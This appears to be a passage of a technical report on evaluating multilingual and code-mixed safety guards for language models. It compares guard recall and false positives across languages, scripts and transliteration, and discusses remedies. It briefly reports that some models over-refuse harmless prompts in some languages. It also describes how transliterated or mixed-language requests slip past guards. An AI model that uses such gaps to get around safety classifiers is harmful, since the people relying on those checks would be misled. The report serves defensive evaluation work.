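Some of the disagreement is also harmless. If a model explains a subject safely in Hindi and refuses to discuss it in Odia, the labels differ but neither answer is dangerous. The grader adds noise too, since its agreement with human annotators had a kappa of 0.64. The result is still good evidence that behaviour changes with language, but it doesn't mean nearly nine in ten prompts become unsafe in some language.

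Refusals of harmless questions were a serious problem for some models. An early 7-billion-parameter Mistral model refused 61.6% of the harmless control prompts in Punjabi. The models generally gave more refusals and ambiguous answers in Odia, Kannada and Punjabi, and more safe answers in Hindi and Marathi. Several of the ten models are now old, so these rates may not apply to current systems.

An operator needs results for both the target model and the guard because, as with differently worded requests, the number of harmful answers that get through is A × (1 − R), with A and R now measured in each language. At its measured rates, Grok would answer 220 of 1,000 harmful requests in English and 123 of 1,000 in Bengali. If a guard caught 90% of the answered requests in English but 60% in Bengali, 22 harmful answers would get through in English and 49 in Bengali, even though Grok answers fewer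 harmful requests in Bengali.

### What response scoring adds

Response scoring can correct some errors that a prompt check makes in languages the guard handles poorly. If the guard misclassifies a harmless Hindi question as harmful, the target model may still give an answer that the guard can recognise as harmless. If the target model misinterprets a harmful request and writes something irrelevant, the guard doesn't need to block it. A response may also be easier for the guard to classify when the model answers a Swahili question in English.

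Models usually answer in the user's language, so a guard that is weak in that language will often have the same weakness when it checks the response. On PolyGuardPrompts, Zhao and colleagues report lower F1 for responses than for prompts in every major guard. Qwen3Guard scores 85 on prompts and 71 on responses, and Nemotron's guard scores 80 and 60. Differences in how common harmful prompts and harmful responses are may explain part of the gap. *BabelSafe*'s responses were deliberately written to be borderline. Recall on them was 3% for Qwen3Guard, 9% for Nemotron's guard and 44% for GPT-OSS-Safeguard with the relevant rule in its input.

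The language of the policy can also change a guard's verdict. In *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, a Mozilla.ai blog post, Pakzad and Nissani tested three guards on answers to questions that asylum seekers and the officials who interview them might ask. They wrote 30 scenarios in English, translated them into Farsi, and collected answers from three target models. Each guard then judged every answer under an English policy and an equivalent Farsi one, which should ideally produce the same verdict.

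| Guard | What counted as a changed verdict | Answers whose verdict changed |
|---|---|---|
| FlowJudge | A difference of at least 2 on a 5-point scale | 3 of 180 (2%) |
| GPT-5-nano | A switch between pass and fail | About 27 of 180 (15%) |
| Glider | A difference of at least 2 on a 5-point scale | 78 of 180 (43%) |

FlowJudge may have been stable because it gave most answers high scores. It also scored answers higher than the human annotator did, particularly those in Farsi. For Mistral Small's answers, its average score was 1.18 points above the human score in Farsi and 0.43 points above it in English. Glider gave lower scores than the annotator, and in five of six comparisons its scores were lower still under the Farsi policy.

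Pakzad and Nissani repeated the GPT-5-nano test three times and report the average, but not how often the model's verdict changed between runs with the same policy, so some of its 15% could be random variation. Only one annotator, who was also one of the researchers, provided the human scores. Glider's results still give operators a reason to test the exact policy text that the guard will receive, including its translation, and to run the test more than once.

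The post also gives the example of telling someone to contact their country's embassy, which is usually sensible advice but could expose a political asylum seeker to persecution. A response guard can catch this advice only if its policy explains the danger, so a guard that reads responses still needs local knowledge.

### Choosing a remedy

The remedies address different causes:

| Remedy | Poor knowledge of the language | Mostly English labels | Shifted scores | Local differences in harm |
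|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translate, then classify | Yes, if the translator is good | Yes | Mostly | No |
| Train on translated data | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |
| Train on native data | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Set thresholds by language | No | No | Yes | No |
| Add the local policy to the input | No | No | No | Yes, if the guard can apply it |

Translating every message into English lets an operator keep a strong English guard and its threshold, but it adds a model call and a delay. At 50 tokens per second, a translator needs two seconds to write a 100-token message, and the guard can't classify the whole message until the translation is finished. The translation can also lose the meaning. If a guard catches 90% of harmful requests in English and 4% of translations lose the harmful intent, recall falls to about 86%. None of the studies above compared this approach directly with a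 multilingual guard.

Translation caused several problems during the preparation of HaloGuard's training data that could also affect live messages. Translation models tended to turn slang into formal prose, which could remove an insult or a sign of a joke. Some also refused to translate harmful text, and one Swahili refusal entered the dataset with the label "harmless". In a live system, a guard that received such a refusal instead of the user's request would probably let the original message through. The application should therefore detect refusals and treat them as failed translations.

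Training on translated data moves most of the work to development, so the guard needs no extra step for each message. PolyGuard's training set has 1.91 million examples in 17 languages, including machine translations and real conversations. Nvidia adapted an English dataset to other cultures, producing 386,661 examples in nine languages. *CREST* (2025) is designed to avoid collecting data in every language. It groups 100 languages by similarity and trains a small multilingual encoder on translations into 13 well-resourced languages that represent the groups.

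Translated data needs checks in each language. The Astroware team had to remove repetitive nonsense from more than a quarter of one provider's Yoruba translations. In an Amharic trial, an automated checker rejected 29 of 30 translations that manual review found accurate, so the team turned that check off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba. Harmless examples need translating as well as harmful ones. HaloGuard still did badly in Hindi and Thai, so including a language in the training data doesn't guarantee good results in it.

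Data from native speakers takes the most work to collect, but it can include local slang, slurs and kinds of harm that no English dataset contains. Aya Red-teaming has about 900 prompts per language, which is enough for a useful test but small for a training set. An operator with a limited budget could train on translations and reserve the native prompts for testing, to find what the translations left out. Adding the local policy to the input takes less work, but the guard must be able to follow the policy in the language it is written in.

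Setting a separate threshold for each language takes little labelled data. The operator can collect ordinary harmless messages in each language and set the threshold to flag 1% of them, the rate Karne used. With 2,000 messages per language, the 95% margin of error on that 1% is about 0.4 percentage points, and forty languages would need 80,000 messages. The application must also identify each message's language before choosing a threshold. Language identification is unreliable for very short texts and has no single right answer for messages that mix languages.

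Equal false positive rates don't give equal protection, as the estimate for HaloGuard in Hindi illustrates. The operator could instead keep the original threshold and send only flagged Hindi messages through translation and a second check. This would remove some false alarms without blocking users at the first stage, but it would avoid little translation, because at least two thirds of Hindi messages would still need it.

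## Testing code-mixed and transliterated input

Bilingual people often combine two languages in one message (code-mixing) or type a language such as Hindi in Latin letters (transliteration). Single-language test sets leave out code-mixed messages, so a guard can do well on both the English and Hindi sets and still fail on a message that combines the two languages.

### How people mix languages

Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, has more than 350 million speakers in India, according to *"Hinglish" Language* (Gupta, 2019). Some people switch languages between sentences, as in "I'm running late. Tum log shuru karo" (you all start). Others switch within a sentence, as in "Aaj ki meeting cancel ho gayi" (today's meeting has been cancelled), which uses the English words "meeting" and "cancel" in a Hindi sentence structure. Linguists call Hindi the matrix language of this sentence and English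 the embedded language.

Singlish, the everyday English of Singapore, borrows from Malay, Tamil and Hokkien, a Chinese language. In "The queue so long, we go makan first lah", "makan" is Malay for "eat" and "lah" adds emphasis.

The choice of script adds further variation:

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| English | Today's meeting has been cancelled |
| Hindi | आज की बैठक रद्द हो गई |
| Mixture, each language in its own script | आज की meeting cancel हो गई |
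| Mixture in Latin letters | Aaj ki meeting cancel ho gayi |

Hindi, Bengali, Marathi and Urdu speakers often write their languages in Latin letters because they are easier to type, as Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* Chinese, Japanese and Korean speakers usually keep their own script. Hindi has no standard spelling in Latin letters, so "gayi" can also appear as "gai", and the word for "not" as "nahin", "nahi" or "nhi".

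Researchers measure how heavily a text is mixed with the Code-Mixing Index,

CMI = (N − M + P) / N,

where N is the number of words, M is the number in the most common language, and P is the number of places where the language changes. The example about the meeting has six words, four of them Hindi, and two changes of language, so its index is (6 − 4 + 2) / 6 = 0.67. A text in one language scores zero.

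### Why skill in each language is not enough

A common word in its usual spelling may be a single token for a language model, but a transliterated word often breaks into fragments, and each spelling can break differently. The guard then has to learn that several token sequences mean the same thing. Transliteration also removes distinctions. For example, when Bangla is written in Latin letters, long and short vowels look the same and several consonants are written as "s", as Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues (2026) note in *BanglaShield*.

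Some transliterated words look like words in another language. *JU_NLP at HinglishEval* (2022) includes a sentence about news of a deed in France that begins "france men is ek deed ki news". Here "men" is Hindi for "in" and "is" is Hindi for "this". A program that identifies languages word by word could easily label both as English.

Such errors matter when an application translates messages before classifying them. *X-Guard* (Upadhayay and Behzadan, 2025) describes a guard that divides a message into sentences or groups of words, assigns one language to each piece, and translates the non-English pieces before classification. If it labels a Hinglish sentence as English, the classifier receives the Hindi words untranslated. The translator can also make mistakes when the language is identified correctly. In one example, it turned a sentence about villagers, written in the Indian language Maithili,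 into one about the Gaza Strip, although the classifier still reached the right verdict.

Guards also have few labelled examples of mixed text to learn from. The survey *Code-Mixing and Code-Switching for Text in the LLM Era* (Gupta, Jayarao and colleagues, 2026) reports that naturally occurring labelled data is scarce and that most research covers language pairs that include English.

### What mixing does to general language models

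Winata and colleagues tested eleven language models on CodeMixQA, a set of difficult factual questions. They had language models rewrite each English question as a mixture of English and one of 12 other languages. Four of those languages also had a version in Latin letters, for a total of 16 variants. On average, F1 was about 11% lower on the mixed questions than on the English ones. The loss varied widely between models. F1 fell from 40.1 to 36.8 for GPT-4.1 and from 22.3 to 16.5 for the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS.

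Models' performance tended to drop less on more heavily mixed text. This correlation may partly reflect the languages involved, because the Japanese and Korean texts were among the least mixed and the Italian texts among the most. It does not show that adding more foreign words to a given message makes it easier for a model.

The effect also depends on which language is the matrix language, the one that supplies the sentence's grammar. Mohamed, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in the Mix*, replaced nouns in English reading, knowledge and reasoning tests with Arabic, German, French or Chinese ones. The accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 59% to between 48% and 52%. Putting English words into tests in other languages often raised accuracy. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model improved from 35% to 48% on Arabic tests, probably because it knew the English words better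 than the Arabic ones they replaced. A mixed message can therefore be harder for a guard than the same message in English, but easier than the same message entirely in the other language.

*Code-Switching Information Retrieval* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied how mixing languages changes the vectors that models use to represent text. Bilingual annotators rewrote English search queries with some Chinese words, and search programs then looked for the same English documents. The average search score fell from 47.2 to 35.3 with e5-large-v2, a mainly English encoder, and from 69.9 to 66.2 with a much larger multilingual encoder from Qwen.

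In the English-centred encoder, the original and mixed queries formed two separate clusters, even though they asked for the same things. A guard built on such an encoder learns to separate safe from unsafe text in the region its training examples occupy. A mixed message may fall outside that region, where the guard's boundary is unreliable. On a tweet sentiment test, the same encoder's score fell from 74.0 to 57.5 when the tweets included Chinese.

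### Three guards on the same Bangla prompts

All of this evidence concerns general language models and encoders. Kabir and colleagues provide the most direct measurement on guards. They took 2,049 Bangla prompts from existing datasets and used a translation model to write each one in Latin letters. They also made a mixed version by replacing about 40% of the words with English, Hindi or Urdu ones. Three guards then judged each prompt without a response:

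| Guard | Measure | Bangla script | Mixed | Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | Recall | 42.7% | 39.9% | 48.2% |
| | False positive rate | 1.0% | 1.0% | 19.8% |
| PolyGuard (7B) | Recall | 67.3% | 64.8% | 39.6% |
| | False positive rate | 2.3% | 2.4% | 5.6% |
| IndicGuard (4B) | Recall | 69.7% | 67.7% | 37.1% |
| | False positive rate | 10.6% | 9.9% | 4.7% |

Code-mixing lowers recall by only two or three percentage points, but transliteration into Latin letters lowers it by 28 points for PolyGuard and 33 for IndicGuard. Llama Guard's recall rises, but so does its false positive rate, from 1.0% to 19.8%. Most of the harmless prompts are customer complaints about products, so a shop using Llama Guard could block many ordinary customers because of how they type.

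Recall is low even in Bangla script, partly because the unsafe prompts include insults that ask for nothing dangerous. But PolyGuard's recall also drops on the most severe requests, from 83.8% in Bangla script to 55.5% in Latin letters.

The small effect of mixing is only limited reassurance, because the mixed prompts keep their Bangla words in Bangla script. The test therefore leaves out the Latin-letter mixture that many Bangla speakers type. Software produced both the mixed and the Latin-letter versions, and nobody checked them by hand. Some are ungrammatical, and automatic transliteration probably spells words more consistently than people do.

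### Singlish and RabakBench

*Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) presents RabakBench, a safety benchmark for Singapore. The benchmark has 1,341 Singlish texts, each translated into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. About 41% of the Singlish texts are comments from local web forums, and 37% are comments that the team adapted into requests. Language models wrote the other 22% to provoke errors in five existing guards, and a person removed nonsensical results. Three language models labelled the texts by majority vote, with an average kappa of 0.70 against human labels.

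Chua and colleagues tested 13 guards, using a threshold of 0.5 for those that return a score. They report F1 but not recall. The possible range of recall R follows from F1 and the share of unsafe texts s, which is 76.6%:

F1 / (2 − F1) ≤ R ≤ F1 / (s(2 − F1)).

The lower limit applies if the guard flags no harmless text, and the upper limit if it flags all of it.

| Guard | F1, Singlish | Implied recall, Singlish | F1, Chinese | F1, Malay | F1, Tamil |
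|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard (20B) | 81.7 | 69–90% | 86.6 | 81.6 | 76.7 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 79.0 | 65–85% | 82.5 | 84.3 | 83.3 |
| WildGuard (7B) | 78.9 | 65–85% | 68.8 | 39.0 | 2.3 |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 60.5 | 43–57% | 54.2 | 65.9 | 73.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 54.8 | 38–49% | 53.1 | 52.8 | 46.8 |

A guard that flagged every text would have an F1 of 86.7, higher than any score in this table. RabakBench's F1 scores are therefore useful for finding guards that miss a lot of harmful text, but they are a poor measure of over-blocking. Chua and colleagues describe one common false alarm. Singlish speakers use a phrase about jumping onto train tracks to express frustration, and most guards flagged it as a serious risk of self-harm.

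The results don't isolate the effect of code-mixing, because RabakBench has no standard English version of the same texts. WildGuard's F1 of 78.9 is below its average of 86.1 on English benchmarks, but those benchmarks contain different harms and a different share of unsafe texts. Llama Guard 3 was also one of the five guards that the generated texts were designed to fool, which may have lowered its score.

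*SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) points out another limit of RabakBench, that its forum material mostly reflects people talking to each other rather than to a chatbot. SEA-SafeguardBench's prompts cover seven Southeast Asian languages, each paired with English, and native speakers wrote or checked all of them. The pairing would help separate the effect of language from that of content, but a benchmark that tests each language separately doesn't replace a test of code-mixed input.

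### Where the evidence on guards is thin

There are few published tests of guards on Hinglish, though many people use it. Gupta trained a classifier to sort Hinglish text into abusive, hateful and inoffensive, but the text came from social media posts, not requests to an assistant. HaloGuard has a high false positive rate in Hindi, but that result may not hold for Hinglish, since a guard can classify the same language differently when it is written in Latin letters.

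Upadhayay and Behzadan tested their guard on 100 prompts that switch languages between sentences, half of them safe. It classified 83% correctly, compared with 62% for Llama Guard 3. With so few prompts, the margins of error are about 7 and 10 percentage points, so the difference is probably real but its size is uncertain. Accuracy also doesn't determine recall. Llama Guard's recall could be anywhere from 24%, if all 38 of its errors were unsafe prompts it missed, to 100%, if all were safe prompts it flagged. The test didn't cover switching within a sentence, where the text is harder to divide into pieces for translation.

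### How target models respond

Studies of target models disagree about how often mixed-language requests lead to harmful answers. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which mixed-language attacks succeeded 46.7% more often than English ones. Kabir and colleagues cite a study of South Asian languages that found lower success rates for mixed or transliterated requests.

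Zhou and colleagues tested whether refusal rates depend on which part of an English request is in another language. They used 190 harmful requests, four target models, and Chinese and Spanish as the second languages. In seven of the eight comparisons, moving the second language to a different part of the request changed the refusal rate by about 5 percentage points or less, and none of those differences was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The eighth difference was 13.7 points and remained significant. Testing only one mixed version of each request could therefore give a misleading result for some models.

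Kabir and colleagues gave six models the 1,037 Bangla prompts that sought harmful help. On average, the models complied with 35.8% of them in Bangla script and 34.0% in Latin letters. When PolyGuard screened the prompts first, the rates fell to 19.6% and 22.5%. These averages imply that PolyGuard caught 45% of the requests the models would otherwise have answered in Bangla script and 34% of those in Latin letters. Its recall on all 1,037 prompts was higher, at 69% and 43%, so it did worse on the requests the models would have answered, where screening matters most. The guards in Karne's English study also did worse on such requests.

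The averages combine opposite changes in different models. With PolyGuard as the safety classifier, one target model complied with 20% of the requests in Bangla script and 32% in Latin letters, while another model's rate fell from 20% to 12%. The second model also handled harmless parts of the test badly in Latin letters, so it probably misunderstood many requests. The absolute rates are rough because the two automated judges agreed in only 48% of cases on whether a model had complied, and a third model settled most of the disagreements.

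### A four-way parallel test

A tester can measure the effect of mixing by writing every message in the four forms from the table about the cancelled meeting. The guard should use the product's normal threshold for all four forms. With 200 harmful and 500 harmless messages, this makes 2,800 texts. For each form, the 95% margin of error is then at most 7 percentage points for recall and about 0.9 points for a false positive rate of 1%.

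Native speakers who mix the languages themselves should write the mixtures. *HinGE* (Srivastava and Singh, 2021) is a good example to follow. In this dataset, people wrote Hinglish versions of matching Hindi and English sentences. The paper also found that standard automatic measures of text quality work poorly on Hinglish, so people have to check the mixtures too. If a language model writes the first draft, reviewers should look for English grammar with foreign words inserted. Winata and colleagues found that native speakers considered such text less natural, while language models did better on it, so testing on it could make a guard look more reliable than it is.

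Several people should write the Latin-letter versions without agreeing on spellings, because one person's habits would make the test too uniform. A second reviewer should confirm that each version has the same meaning and deserves the same label. Rewriting a faulty version is better than dropping the message. Zhou and colleagues kept only requests that passed automatic checks in all nine of their versions, which removed all 28 copyright requests that had reached that stage.

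The harmless messages should come mainly from the product's ordinary traffic, with a smaller group of local idioms that sound alarming. Singaporeans, for example, call a good noodle dish "die die must try", meaning you absolutely have to try it. The tester should report the false positive rate on these idioms separately, since they are rarer in real traffic than in the test.

The pattern across the four forms suggests a cause:

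| Result | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Only English does well | The guard is weak in the second language | A better multilingual guard, or translation |
| Both single languages do well, both mixtures do badly | Mixing | Mixed training data |
| Only the Latin-letter mixture does badly | Script or spelling | Converting the script, or training data in Latin letters |
| False positives rise in one form | The guard treats that form as a sign of danger | Harmless training messages in that form |

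Because every message appears in all four forms, the tester can count how many verdicts change between two of them. Suppose 30 harmful messages are caught in Hindi but missed in the Latin-letter mixture, and 6 change the other way. McNemar's test, which Kabir and colleagues also used, gives

χ² = (|30 − 6| − 1)² / (30 + 6) = 14.7.

A value above 3.84 is unlikely to be chance at the usual 5% level, so the change of form almost certainly hurts this guard.

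### Converting the script

An application can convert Latin-letter text back to its native script before the guard reads it. Kabir and colleagues' results suggest that restoring every Bangla prompt perfectly would raise PolyGuard's recall from 39.6% to 67.3%. A real converter would raise it less, because it must identify each word's language and handle inconsistent spelling. Like translation, conversion also adds a step before each check.

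Gupta and colleagues recommend the opposite conversion, from native script to Latin letters, for general language models that struggle with non-Latin scripts, because Latin letters overlap more with a mainly English vocabulary. The Bangla results are a good reason to test that advice before applying it to guards. PolyGuard and IndicGuard did much better with the native script, and Llama Guard had higher recall with Latin letters but also far more false alarms.

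### Training on synthetic mixtures

Developers can instead add mixed and transliterated text to a guard's training data. Kabir and colleagues trained a small encoder, BanglaShield, on each form of their prompts and on all three together. These are its F1 scores, averaged over four levels of severity:

| Training data | Tested on Bangla script | Tested on mixed text | Tested on Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|
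| Bangla script | 87.2 | 76.3 | 39.4 |
| Mixed text | 81.2 | 85.9 | 42.9 |
| Latin letters | 44.7 | 34.6 | 80.2 |
| All three | 87.8 | 88.3 | 84.4 |

Training on one script hardly helps with the other, so a guard needs examples in both. The high scores in the last row probably won't carry over to live messages, because the same software transliterated the training and test prompts and gave both sets the same spelling patterns. Also, 576 of the 698 harmless test prompts came from product reviews that the team turned into requests with fixed templates. BanglaShield misses at most 1% of unsafe prompts in any form, but it could achieve much of that by recognising the templates.

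Gupta and colleagues describe a study in which a smaller set of synthetic text, filtered for quality, worked better than the full set. Mohamed and colleagues found that training general models on mixed text recovered only part of the lost accuracy. As with translated data, the training set needs harmless examples in every form.

### Building a guard locally

A team that knows the local mix of languages can collect real slang and label it by local standards. *LionGuard* (2024) introduced a classifier for Singlish, and *LionGuard 2* (2025) extended it to Chinese, Malay and, in part, Tamil. *LionGuard 2* reports a higher F1 than commercial and open systems across 17 datasets. Chua and colleagues' comparison of 13 guards includes neither version, so it doesn't test that claim.

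Training a guard on local language can leave gaps elsewhere. The first paper lists six example texts. LionGuard caught three that were full of local slang, all of which the other systems missed. The three it missed were in fairly standard English, and at least one other system caught each of them. Six chosen examples can't establish an error rate, but they are a reason to test a local guard on plain English as well.

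An operator could run a local guard alongside a general one and block a message if either flags it, but this would cause more false alarms. Local slang also changes, so the operator needs native speakers to keep adding new expressions to the test set, and to the training data when the guard starts to miss them.
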